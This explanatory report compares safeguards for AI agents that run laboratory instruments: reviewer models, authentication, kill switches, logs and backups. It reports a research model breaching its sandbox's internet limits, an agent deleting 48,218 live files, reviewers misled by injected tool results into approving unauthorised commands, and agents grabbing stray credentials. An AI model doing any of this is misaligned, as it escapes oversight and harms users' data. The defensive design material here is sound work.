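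The reviewer weighs the risk of an action against how clearly the user authorised it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one with sufficient authorisation.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a shell command that deletes raw data in the project | Yes, by default | No, if the project is writable |
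| Gives the reviewer the agent's messages to the user | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Gives the reviewer tool results | No, apart from selected facts | Yes |
| Further information | Claude Code adds facts such as uncommitted changes | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in total, then it asks the user | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn, then it stops the turn |
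| User's approval after a refusal | Clears most blocks if it is specific enough | Allows one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer can refuse again |

The entries for Codex come from OpenAI's May 2026 documentation. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, so some details may have changed.

The first row matters most for experiments. Codex's reviewer won't see a command that deletes raw data from a writable folder, which is another reason to make that folder read-only. In the branch case, Codex would review the deletion whichever branches the agent chose, because deleting local ones changes Git's records and deleting remote ones needs the network. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, its reviewer could also read the list of branches and notice the colleague's name. But the reviewer also reads whatever an attacker has put in a tool result, and Trębacz and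 colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands that the user hadn't authorised.

### Tired people and misread consent

Supporters of human approval argue that only the user knows what they meant, while a model has to infer it from a few words. Anthropic's experience supports this. When its engineers examined dangerous actions that the classifier had allowed, they found that in most cases it had correctly identified the danger but was wrong about consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated one approval as permission for similar actions later, so a user who had approved deleting one remote branch might later lose 14. The engineers tried changing the prompt, but every fix they found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

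Supporters of using a second model to review actions reply that people understand the purpose of a task only if they are still reading the approval prompts. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while the classifier's performance stayed the same. A model can also review actions at night, when nobody is awake to approve them.

The second model may share the agent's blind spots, because both companies normally use one of their own models to review their agent. This weakness is harder to measure. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, because such an agent could write a request that looks harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

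Each reply is strongest when the other version is designed carelessly. People judge badly when they face hundreds of prompts, but they don't need to see that many. *Permissions and sandboxing* tells students to treat a prompt they click without reading as a sign that a rule needs fixing. When consent is vague, a model does badly, but the harness can pass those cases to a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

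It therefore seems best to let a model judge routine actions and have people review the few that can't be undone. Laboratories can set this up now, because it is easy to tell in advance which actions will use up a sample. The developer of an instrument's MCP server can mark the tool that starts an injection as requiring a person's approval. Auto mode then sends each such request straight to the user, even if the classifier would have approved it.

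## The case for authenticating everyone who commands an agent or instrument

A person's approval protects an experiment only if the software can verify who gave it. A stranger who can send messages from the researcher's account can also approve an injection, and checks on the well, volume and budget will not stop it. People who put authentication first argue that a correct permission is worthless if anyone can pose as its holder. They want every person, agent and machine to prove its identity before any software authorises it to act.

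A remote experiment usually has two links to protect. A person steers the agent by phone, chat or web page, and the agent commands an instrument over a network. An attacker who poses as the researcher gains whatever authority the agent has, and the instrument's checks will pass because the commands come from the genuine agent. An attacker who can reach the instrument directly can skip every check in the agent's harness.

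### One remote command, step by step

Suppose the agent is working through plate 7, and at 17:20 the researcher, on a train, wants a repeat measurement of well B3. A careful system would handle the command like this:

1. The researcher unlocks the laboratory's app with a fingerprint. The phone keeps a private key in its security chip, and the laboratory recorded the matching public key when it enrolled the phone. The server can therefore identify both the person and the device.
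2. The app writes the command as fixed fields: the well, the volume, the intended recipient, the time, an expiry one minute later and a random number that it will never use again. It signs all of them with the private key.
3. The server checks the signature against the public key. If anyone has changed B3 to D7 on the way, the check fails.
4. The server confirms that the command hasn't expired and that the random number is new, then records the number.
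5. An authorisation server gives the agent a short-lived token that names both the researcher and the agent. It works only at the service that runs this instrument.
6. That service confirms that the token is meant for it and looks up the researcher's current rights. If the laboratory withdrew her access at noon, it refuses. Otherwise the gate compares the request with the permission for plate 7.

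The fourth step prevents replay, in which an attacker records a valid command and sends it again. A signature doesn't help here, because the copy is as valid as the original. If t is the time of signing, L the command's lifetime, n its random number and N the set of numbers already used, the server accepts the command only if

t ≤ now ≤ t + L and n ∉ N

The random number stops an attacker from repeating the injection within the minute, and the time limit means the server doesn't have to store every number forever. Phone and server clocks differ slightly, so a real system allows a few seconds either way and keeps the numbers that much longer. It also has to check and record each number in one indivisible step, for the same reason that a gate must check a budget and deduct from it together.

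A legitimate retry passes the replay check because the app signs it as a new message with a new random number. Preventing a second injection therefore also requires a key that identifies the underlying request, as in ScopeGate.

### Certificates, tokens and the keys behind them

Laboratories can use TLS, the existing protocol that secures websites. When a browser connects to a secure site, the site must present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the connecting program must do the same, so an instrument can refuse any computer without a certificate that the laboratory recognises. But a certificate usually identifies a machine or program, not the person using it. The protection also ends where the connection ends, which may be at a proxy before the instrument. A signed command can still be verified beyond that point.

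OAuth lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. The user signs in to an authorisation server and agrees to certain kinds of access, and the server gives the program a token. By default it is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it.

A sender-bound token works only for a program that holds a particular private key. In one method, DPoP, the program signs a proof for each request containing the web address, the time and a unique identifier. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce this proof, but an attacker who controls the agent's computer may be able to if the key is usable there. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so it can't replace a signature over the well and volume.

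Tokens leak often enough for this to matter. In the NIST post *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argues for building agents on a strong identity foundation. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warns against long-lived keys, which can end up as plain text in settings files and logs, and an agent may find stray credentials and use them to widen its access. PocketOS's over-powerful token would have been useless to the agent if bound to a key the agent couldn't reach. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

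### Why a chat account or network address is weak proof

Many people steer agents through chat apps, where a message shows that someone is using an account but not who that person is. Someone may have stolen the password, picked up an unlocked phone or taken over the phone number. In a group channel, every member may be able to instruct the agent. Display names are even weaker evidence of identity because anyone can copy one, so the harness should at least check the platform's permanent account number. The harness should do this itself because the model cannot verify a message that says "this is the lab manager".

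A laboratory can accept questions and harmless requests through chat and ask for stronger proof of identity before any consequential action. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a product that works this way. An agent that finds a flight overnight holds the fare and sends an approval request to the customer's phone, showing the airline, times and total. A sample injection could be approved the same way, with the request showing the well and volume.

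A network address is even weaker evidence of who sent a command. Everyone in a building may share one, and a system that trusts every address on the laboratory's network would accept commands from an infected printer as readily as from the researcher's computer. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched the internet for control panels of Clawdbot (since renamed OpenClaw), an agent that people run on their own machines and steer by chat, and found hundreds. Many required a login, but some let any visitor read the owner's keys and private conversations and run commands.

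The agent's software accepted connections from its own computer without a login, which seems reasonable because only the owner should be using that computer. But some owners had put the software behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors' connections and passes them on. The proxy ran on the same computer, so the software treated every visitor from the internet as the owner.

### What the MCP specification requires

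MCP servers connect agents to both software and instruments, so the protocol's authorisation rules affect remote links to both. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), builds on OAuth. When the agent's software contacts a protected server without a token, the server rejects the request and identifies the authorisation server. The user signs in there through a browser and approves the access. The agent's software then proves that it started the sign-in, receives a token, and includes it in every request.

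Each token must be issued for one particular server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject tokens meant for any other service and forbids it to pass on the agent's token. If an instrument's server needs data from the sample database, it must get a separate token. Without these rules, a compromised instrument server could use the researcher's token everywhere else.

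The specification leaves a good deal to whoever builds and runs the server:

| Matter | What the specification provides | What the laboratory must add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to authorise at all | Optional | A decision to require it |
| Servers on the agent's own computer | They take credentials from their surroundings | Protection for those credentials |
| Stolen tokens | Bearer tokens, preferably short-lived | Binding to a key, if wanted |
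| Repeated commands | A token with every request | Single-use numbers for actions such as injections |
| Fine limits | Named scopes, such as permission to write files | Checks on the well, volume and budget |
| The authorisation server | Standards for communicating with it | Its sign-in rules and its records of who may do what |

An agent can also accumulate scopes during a session. When a server refuses a request because the agent's token lacks a scope, software acting for a user should normally ask for a new token that covers the old scopes as well as the missing one, so that the user doesn't have to approve the same access twice. After a long session, the agent may therefore hold every scope that any step required, rather than only those needed for its current task. A laboratory could avoid this by issuing a separate token for anything that uses up a sample.

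*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six changes to authorisation in the July version and describes them as clarifications of established practice. For example, if a reply names the authorisation server it came from, the agent's software must now check that name, so that a malicious server can't pass itself off as another. An instrument maker that shipped an MCP server in 2025 won't have built to these rules. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) warns that older servers may not have kept up, so "supports MCP" on a data sheet is little evidence of who can command the device.

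Repeated sign-ins have been one of the biggest complaints about MCP. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an optional extension that lets an organisation decide centrally which servers its staff can use, with each person signing in once. This would make it easier for a university to end someone's access when they leave, but a small laboratory may have no central sign-in system to connect.

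### Keeping the agent's identity separate from its user's

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it sign in as its user. Help Net Security describes how a shopping agent does this by collecting the customer's password and one-time code, so the website records an ordinary human login. If an order goes wrong, the logs show the customer as responsible. Some companies have responded by blocking agents, as Amazon did with Meta's agent Muse in September 2026. In a laboratory, if an agent signed in as a researcher and injected a sample at 3 a.m. while she slept, the record would wrongly show that she did it.

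Under delegation, the agent has an identity of its own, and its token names both parties. An OAuth extension for exchanging tokens provides a field for the subject, on whose behalf the work happens, and another for the actor doing it. If the researcher's planning agent asks a measuring agent to run B3, the token can carry the whole chain:

subject: researcher; actor: measuring agent; earlier actor: planning agent

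The service should then allow only what everyone in the chain may do. If R(x) is the set of actions open to x and T is the scope of the task, the permitted set is

R(researcher) ∩ R(planning agent) ∩ R(measuring agent) ∩ T

A data-analysis agent therefore can't operate instruments just because a senior researcher is using it, and a student doesn't gain extra rights by using a powerful agent. The laboratory has to program this rule itself, because under the extension a service bases its decision on the subject and the current actor, and the earlier actors are only a history. The laboratory can also withdraw one agent's access without locking out the researcher.

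NIST's work on agent identity also supports this case. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles, shaped by more than 600 responses to a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what it may do should be separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and plans a practice guide with working examples.

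Most of the necessary parts already exist, though. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes how to authenticate and authorise agents with OAuth and an existing architecture for identifying programs. It defines no new protocol. Its writers work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, so large suppliers may well adopt something like it.

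Authentication matters because other controls, such as delegation, narrow permissions and fixed access rules, depend on it. For example, a budget of 30 measurements per researcher has no effect if anyone can claim to be a new researcher. Authentication does not seem to address the problem of an agent that exceeds its own authority. No outsider posed as the agent's user in any of the best-known cases, and an agent that follows planted instructions will still pass authentication. NIST largely accepts this, and says that stopping a confused deputy takes all three of those other controls together.

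### Claims and heartbeats on laboratory links

Two standards cover much of the communication between software and laboratory equipment. SiLA 2 is designed for laboratory devices, while OPC UA comes from factory automation and has an extension for laboratory and analytical devices.

SiLA 2 encrypts connections with TLS. It also defines a login that returns a token and a lock that reserves a device for one client, but manufacturers can leave both out. In OPC UA, the client and server can authenticate each other with certificates, and a user can log in separately over the same connection. OPC UA also numbers messages so that the receiver can reject a replayed one. However, an OPC UA server can offer a mode with no security and accept anonymous users, perhaps because someone chose those settings during installation and never changed them. A laboratory therefore has to test what a device accepts,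 for example by trying to connect without a certificate.

Commands from two genuine senders can still conflict. If an agent starts an injection while a colleague is changing the solvent, the result is useless even though both are authorised. An exclusive claim prevents this by reserving the instrument for one holder, as in the dye campaign. The claim has to expire, because an agent that crashes would otherwise keep the instrument reserved all night.

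Letting claims expire creates another risk. Suppose an agent holding claim 41 freezes. The claim lapses, and a colleague takes claim 42 and loads her own plate. The agent then recovers and sends the injection command it had prepared. The instrument must compare the claim number in each command with the current one and refuse any command carrying claim 41. SiLA 2's lock provides this protection by requiring each command to carry the current lock's identifier.

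A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running and connected. If the harness sends one every h seconds and the instrument treats contact as lost after k missed messages in a row, the instrument will react between (k − 1)h and kh seconds after the break. With h = 5 and k = 3, that is 10 to 15 seconds.

A smaller k makes the device react faster but causes more false alarms. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, a device that waits for three misses will raise a false alarm about once every two months, while one that waits for two will do so nearly twice a day. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms will probably be more frequent than this. A heartbeat also shows only that the harness is running, so the agent might be repeating a pointless measurement and the researcher might be asleep.

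### Why stopping should be easier than starting

Starting an injection should require a valid identity, a live permission, budget and a working log. A stop command should require much less. Let H be the harm from ignoring a stop that was needed, C the cost of an unnecessary stop and p the probability that the stop is needed. Stopping is the better choice when

p > C / (C + H)

If an unnecessary stop wastes a run worth $200 and a missed stop damages $20,000 of equipment, it makes sense to stop whenever the chance of real trouble exceeds about 1%. So anyone in the room should be able to press a physical stop button without logging in. A remote stop still needs authentication, because otherwise a stranger could ruin experiments from anywhere. But any member of the project should be able to send one without a second approval. Restarting should go through every normal check.

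The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitoring detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, as it was expected to. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

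OpenAI has since built a central halt that acts within 35 seconds, one of the safeguards described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), each research job gets an identifier. Whenever the job requests model output, the software running the model checks with a central service that the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitor reports its identifier to the service, which then denies all its further requests. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores the service's earlier answers to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output stops if the central service fails.

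This is a good design for halting an agent, but it doesn't stop what the agent has already started. The script that deleted 48,218 live files needed no further output from the model once it was running. Even if the halt had also killed the script, the script would have deleted about 17,500 files during a 35-second delay, at roughly 500 files a second. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes government guidance from October 2026 that calls for ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". A laboratory needs a separate way to stop each instrument.

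With instruments, the stop itself can do harm, which raises C. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 therefore distinguishes cutting the power at once from bringing a machine to a controlled halt, with the power going off afterwards or staying on. The right choice depends on what the equipment is doing, and the same is true when heartbeats stop arriving:

| Equipment | Sensible response to a routine stop or lost contact | Risk of cutting the power at once |
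|---|---|---|
| Chromatograph in the middle of a run | Finish the run, save the data locally and accept no new injections | Loses a sample that is already in the column |
| Reaction that gives off heat | Stop adding reagent, but keep stirring and cooling | The mixture may overheat |
| Robot arm carrying an open tube | Stop moving and keep the grip closed | The arm may drop the tube |
| Heater under an empty dish | Switch off | None |

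A leak or a fire can justify cutting the power, so the physical shutoff button and the safety interlocks should work without the network. The laboratory also has to store the response to lost contact in each instrument's controller before the run starts, because nobody can send it after the connection is lost.

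## The case for complete logs and reversible changes

An agent with a valid identity can set a signal threshold wrongly in its own project folder. The sandbox allows the edit, and a reviewer may not object because researchers often adjust thresholds. People who favour logs and undo expect some errors like this to pass every check, so they want each change to be visible, traceable to whoever made it and, where possible, reversible.

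The other safeguards work only if someone foresees the problem or recognises it as it happens. A record of each change, with a copy of the earlier version, also helps with errors that nobody predicted. Keeping such a record takes little time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that typically added about 48 microseconds to each action of a simulated agent and used 512 bytes of storage.

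### What a complete entry contains

A complete entry should let someone who wasn't there work out who did what, under which rule and with what result. For the threshold edit, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 15:32:08, from the log server's clock |
| Person | The researcher who started the task |
| Agent | The analysis agent, with its software and model versions |
| Request | Edit a file |
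| Arguments | The peak-finding script, line 41, threshold from 3 to 5 |
| Rule applied | Edits inside the project, version 6 of the rules |
| Decision | Allowed without human approval |
| Effect | File saved |
| File hash before | 9f2c… |
| File hash after | 41ab… |

A hash is a short digest of a file's contents, so the two hashes identify exactly which version the edit replaced and which it created. Nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, so the harness also has to keep the old version.

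Bindschaedler and colleagues also record which documents the agent had read and, for a sub-agent, who delegated the task. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and versions.

Fixed fields make a log much easier to search. In one simulated incident, an investigator needed to find the safety check that had assessed a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only the relevant entry.

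The log should also include refused requests. If an agent asks three times to use a colleague's well, the refusals protect the experiment, but the researcher will want to know about them before giving that agent more freedom. Refusals can also reveal a rule that is too strict. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a laboratory log that records every proposal, decision and device response, so that a researcher can distinguish a bad request from a blocked one or a faulty instrument. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, also logs the result of every authentication attempt.

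The order of writing matters too. For an injection, the gate should work like this:

1. It writes the request and its decision to the log, then waits for confirmation that the entry is on disk.
2. It forwards the request, and the instrument injects the sample.
3. It writes the result to the log.

If the gate crashes after the second step, the log contains a request with no result. The log would look the same if the gate had crashed just before the injection, so the researcher still has to check the instrument, but she knows which well to check. If the gate logged only completed actions, the sample could be gone with no entry to explain it.

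### What a tool-call log misses

When the cleanup script deleted 48,218 live files, a log of tool calls would have shown only the command that started the script. The operating system can record which files each process opens, changes or deletes, and which parent process started it. An investigator can then trace a deletion to the script, and the script to the agent's tool call. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) cites AgentSight, a research tool that collects such records whatever software the agent uses, though only on Linux.

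A log of calls can leave out important kinds of evidence. NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or an MCP tool, but on average it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that its ten test scenarios required.

Errors also occur inside the harness, between tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 agent runs. In some, the harness shortened a long conversation and dropped one of the user's restrictions. In others, it restored an earlier state and an old approval became usable again. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults, while records of everything that moved between the agent's conversation, memory and files exposed 98.3%. The fuller records were designed to expose the kinds of faults that were planted, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

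In a laboratory, the instrument's records should show what it did, including the method it ran and the volume it drew. Matching these records to the agent's requests is hard because the clocks on different devices drift apart and messages can arrive out of order. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose recording each device's time and the known clock differences, and linking every event to the one that caused it. Most of their system is still a design, without systematic tests on hardware.

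### How a hash chain reveals an alteration

Anyone who can edit the log can hide a change. The first defence is append-only storage, in which the harness sends entries to a separate server that lets it add entries but never change or delete them. The server's administrator might still be able to alter one. A hash chain makes this detectable, because each hash depends on both the current entry and the hash before it:

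hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its hash, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first entry has no predecessor, so the log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in its place.

In a toy hash chain, each entry is the volume of an injection in microlitres, and the starting hash, h₀, is 10. Multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the volume and keeping the last two digits gives the next hash. After three injections, someone changes the middle entry from 9 to 5.

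| Entry | Original volume | Stored hash | Volume after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| 2 | 9 | 55 | 5 | 51 |
| 3 | 8 | 93 | 8 | 65 |

To check the log, a program recomputes the hashes from the beginning. At the second entry it gets 51, but the stored hash is 55, so something has changed. If the culprit replaces the 55 with 51, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the program gets 65 and the stored hash is 93. To hide the change, the culprit has to replace every later hash as well.

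The toy function is easy to cheat, because a volume of 109 would also give 55. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite all of it. If they change the stored hashes to 78, 51 and 65, the chain is consistent again, and the only evidence of the change is a copy of the old hash, 93, kept out of their reach. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators fetch the latest hash and keep it in outside storage that nobody can overwrite. A small laboratory could email the hash to a colleague at another institution every evening. Entries written since the last copy can still be rewritten undetected.

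Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash-chained log of 10,000 entries by editing it at ten positions. The chain alone revealed every edit except the one to the final entry, because no later entry depended on that entry. It also failed to detect any case in which an operator kept two internally consistent versions of the history to show to different people. Comparing the versions with hashes published on a blockchain exposed every such case, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. For internal audits, the researchers consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient.

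A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If an agent reaches an instrument by a route that bypasses the gate, the log has no entry for the action but still passes the check. A chain also can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If faulty software records 8 µL when the instrument drew 10 µL, the wrong figure gets a valid hash. Signatures don't solve this because, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. The best remedy is to compare records from two independent sources. If the instrument counted 31 injections and the gate logged 30, someone needs to find out where the extra injection came from.

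### Linking a result to its protocol, data and code

A log lists events in order, but a researcher who doubts a result needs to know which events it depended on. A provenance record supplies these links. The usual standard, W3C PROV, has three basic classes: entities, such as a file or a sample; activities, such as an injection or a calculation; and agents, the people or software responsible for them. For one result from plate 7, the record might contain these links:

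- The table of peaks was generated by a run of the analysis script.
- That run used the script with hash 41ab… and the raw chromatogram for well B3.
- The chromatogram was generated by the 14:05 injection.
- The injection used the sample in B3 and version 3 of the method.
- The measuring agent carried out the injection on behalf of the researcher.

If the threshold of 5 turns out to be wrong, the researcher can follow the links forward from that version of the script to every table it produced. She can also work backwards from a suspicious table to the script, sample and method behind it.

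In the PROV standard, an agent can be a person or software, but earlier extensions for software agents predate language models. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to AI agents in scientific workflows, so that a record can link a model's prompts and replies to the workflow's data and results.

These links show how someone produced a result but not whether the evidence supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, notes that PROV cannot directly express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because judging that requires comparing their contents. The table's provenance would be complete even if the threshold had no scientific justification.

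A complete record doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the run. NovaFabric can replay an agent's run using the model's stored replies, but only two of ten test workloads that used tools finished, because the replay didn't also supply the tools' stored responses.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules often come up in discussions of agent logs, but most academic laboratories probably fall outside all of them.

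In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 applies to electronic records that companies must keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, such as drug manufacturing records. It requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of operators' entries, changes and deletions. A change must not obscure the earlier value. The system must also limit access to authorised people and keep records accurate and easy to retrieve, as Pharmaguideline (2014) summarises. The rule dates from 1997, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili still listed it in September 2026 among the rules that agents' records may have to meet. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but companies still had to follow the underlying record-keeping rules.

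The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is guidance on how to interpret the law on computerised systems used to manufacture medicines. Under this guidance, manufacturers should consider, based on a risk assessment, automatically recording all changes and deletions that affect manufacturing quality. They should also document the reason for each, review the record regularly and check that they can restore their backups. For veterinary medicines, EU manufacturing rules with an annex on computerised systems and data integrity have been directly binding since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

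In July 2025, PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectors, published a draft of a stricter *Annex 11*. The draft says that no user should be able to edit the audit trail, which should show who made each change, when and why, with the old and new values. However, it calls for logging "all manual user interactions", which doesn't clearly include changes made by an agent. A manufacturer that uses agents would be wise to log those too.

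A companion draft on AI, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, says that manufacturers should not use language models in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In less critical work, a qualified person should be responsible for checking that the model's output is suitable. The European Medicines Agency planned to finish both annexes in the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reported that Annex 22 was still a draft. The 2011 text of Annex 11 applies until the revised version takes effect.

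Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and medical devices. The supplier must build in the logging, and under the Act as adopted in 2024, the organisation using the system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The Act doesn't require hash chains. It also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't normally cover an agent built only to screen dyes.

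The dates for these duties have been changing. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the resulting amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, with staggered dates for its provisions.

### Ways to undo a change

A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but only a surviving copy can bring it back. There are four common ways to keep one:

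| Method | What it keeps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Every saved version of a file | The agent can delete the history |
| Snapshot | A whole disk as it was at one moment | Someone deletes the disk and its snapshots together |
| Separate backup | A copy on another system, under another account | The copy is too old, or nobody can restore it |
| Delayed deletion | The deleted item, for a fixed time | Nobody notices in time |

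A snapshot takes up little space at first because the system stores only the blocks that change afterwards. This makes frequent snapshots practical, but they often depend on the disk they protect. Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends exporting the database separately. The PIC/S draft says that backups should be at a safe distance from the original data and on a different logical network. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to delete them.

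Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If a researcher takes ten days to discover that an agent has corrupted a table, every daily copy from before the error will be gone. She will have to restore a weekly copy and repeat up to a week's work.

With delayed deletion, the service only schedules the removal, and the owner can cancel it before the delay ends. Railway's 48-hour delay now covers its API too, so a script or an agent can no longer permanently destroy a volume with a single request. Abdelwahab adds that the company now also delays deleting backups, because the PocketOS request had made them appear unavailable.

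This delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, which learned of the problem the next morning, but too short for a laboratory whose agent deletes a volume on a Friday evening if nobody looks until Monday. It also applies only to deleting the volume. If an agent empties a table inside the database or overwrites good values with bad ones, the volume still exists, so the delay doesn't help and the owner needs a backup.

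Restoring the files may leave the agent in the wrong state, because its saved memory may still include conclusions from the abandoned work. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which the server running the model kept temporary data from steps that the harness had cancelled. This data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the temporary data fixed every case. After undoing an agent's work, it is therefore safest to start a new session and check the agent's saved memory.

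### Objections

A used sample can't be restored, so it has to be protected before the agent acts. A laboratory can hold each injection in a queue for a few minutes so that someone has time to cancel it, much as a system can delay deleting files. Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that holding an agent's external actions until they are checked reduces irreversible mistakes. A researcher can also set aside part of each sample where the agent can't reach it. If a sample is lost anyway, the log shows which results to discard.

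A detailed log can also expose private data, such as patients' names, unpublished results or passwords that the agent came across. Deleting an entry would break the hash chain, so *aiAuthZ* encrypts the private content and stores it separately from the data that the chain covers. When the retention period ends, the software erases the private content and records the erasure. The chain still passes its check, and the log still shows that the agent made a request and what the gate decided.

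Other designs erase content by destroying the key that decrypts it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, destroying an entry's key isn't enough, because the software can derive that key again from the key for the whole batch. They also caution that such erasure may not always satisfy European privacy law, since the remaining details can still identify someone.

Hashing a patient number doesn't hide it well, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashing identifiers with a secret key, so that outsiders can't compute the hashes themselves. It is better to remove passwords before they reach the log. After a repair to its rules, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of credential planted in a test, but a password in an unfamiliar format could still get through.

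The objection that unread logs protect nobody is harder to answer. Anthropic had the transcript of the false police tip for 72 days before anyone found it. Nobody can read every entry from an agent that works all night, and the PIC/S draft says that doing so may not be effective. It recommends targeted reviews by people who weren't involved in the work, normally before a batch of medicine goes on sale. In research, the equivalent would be a colleague checking every change to thresholds, exclusions and test data before the group relies on a result. Software can flag these changes and compare the gate's count of injections with the instrument's, and other models can read the rest of the log.

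Some errors appear only when someone reads many entries together. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems for a drug company. Staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. His team then compared several months of ratings by site and found that one site had never received a high rating, although some of its problems deserved one. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, and this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find them.

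How often people read the log also determines how long deleted data should stay recoverable. A laboratory that reviews its log every Monday needs a deletion delay of more than a week, because an agent might delete something just after one review and nobody would notice until the next.

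## Do people, models or fixed rules catch more dangerous actions?

A person, a model or a fixed rule can block a dangerous action before it happens, which is better than using a log or a backup to deal with it afterwards. Each can fail by allowing a dangerous action (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). A fair comparison needs both rates, because a judge that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero.

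### One planted command, 1,053 testers

The largest direct comparison comes from Anthropic, which makes one of the judges. In August 2026 it published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, paid by a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text had changed.

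The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
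| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may be because testers who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the later results. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low score, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

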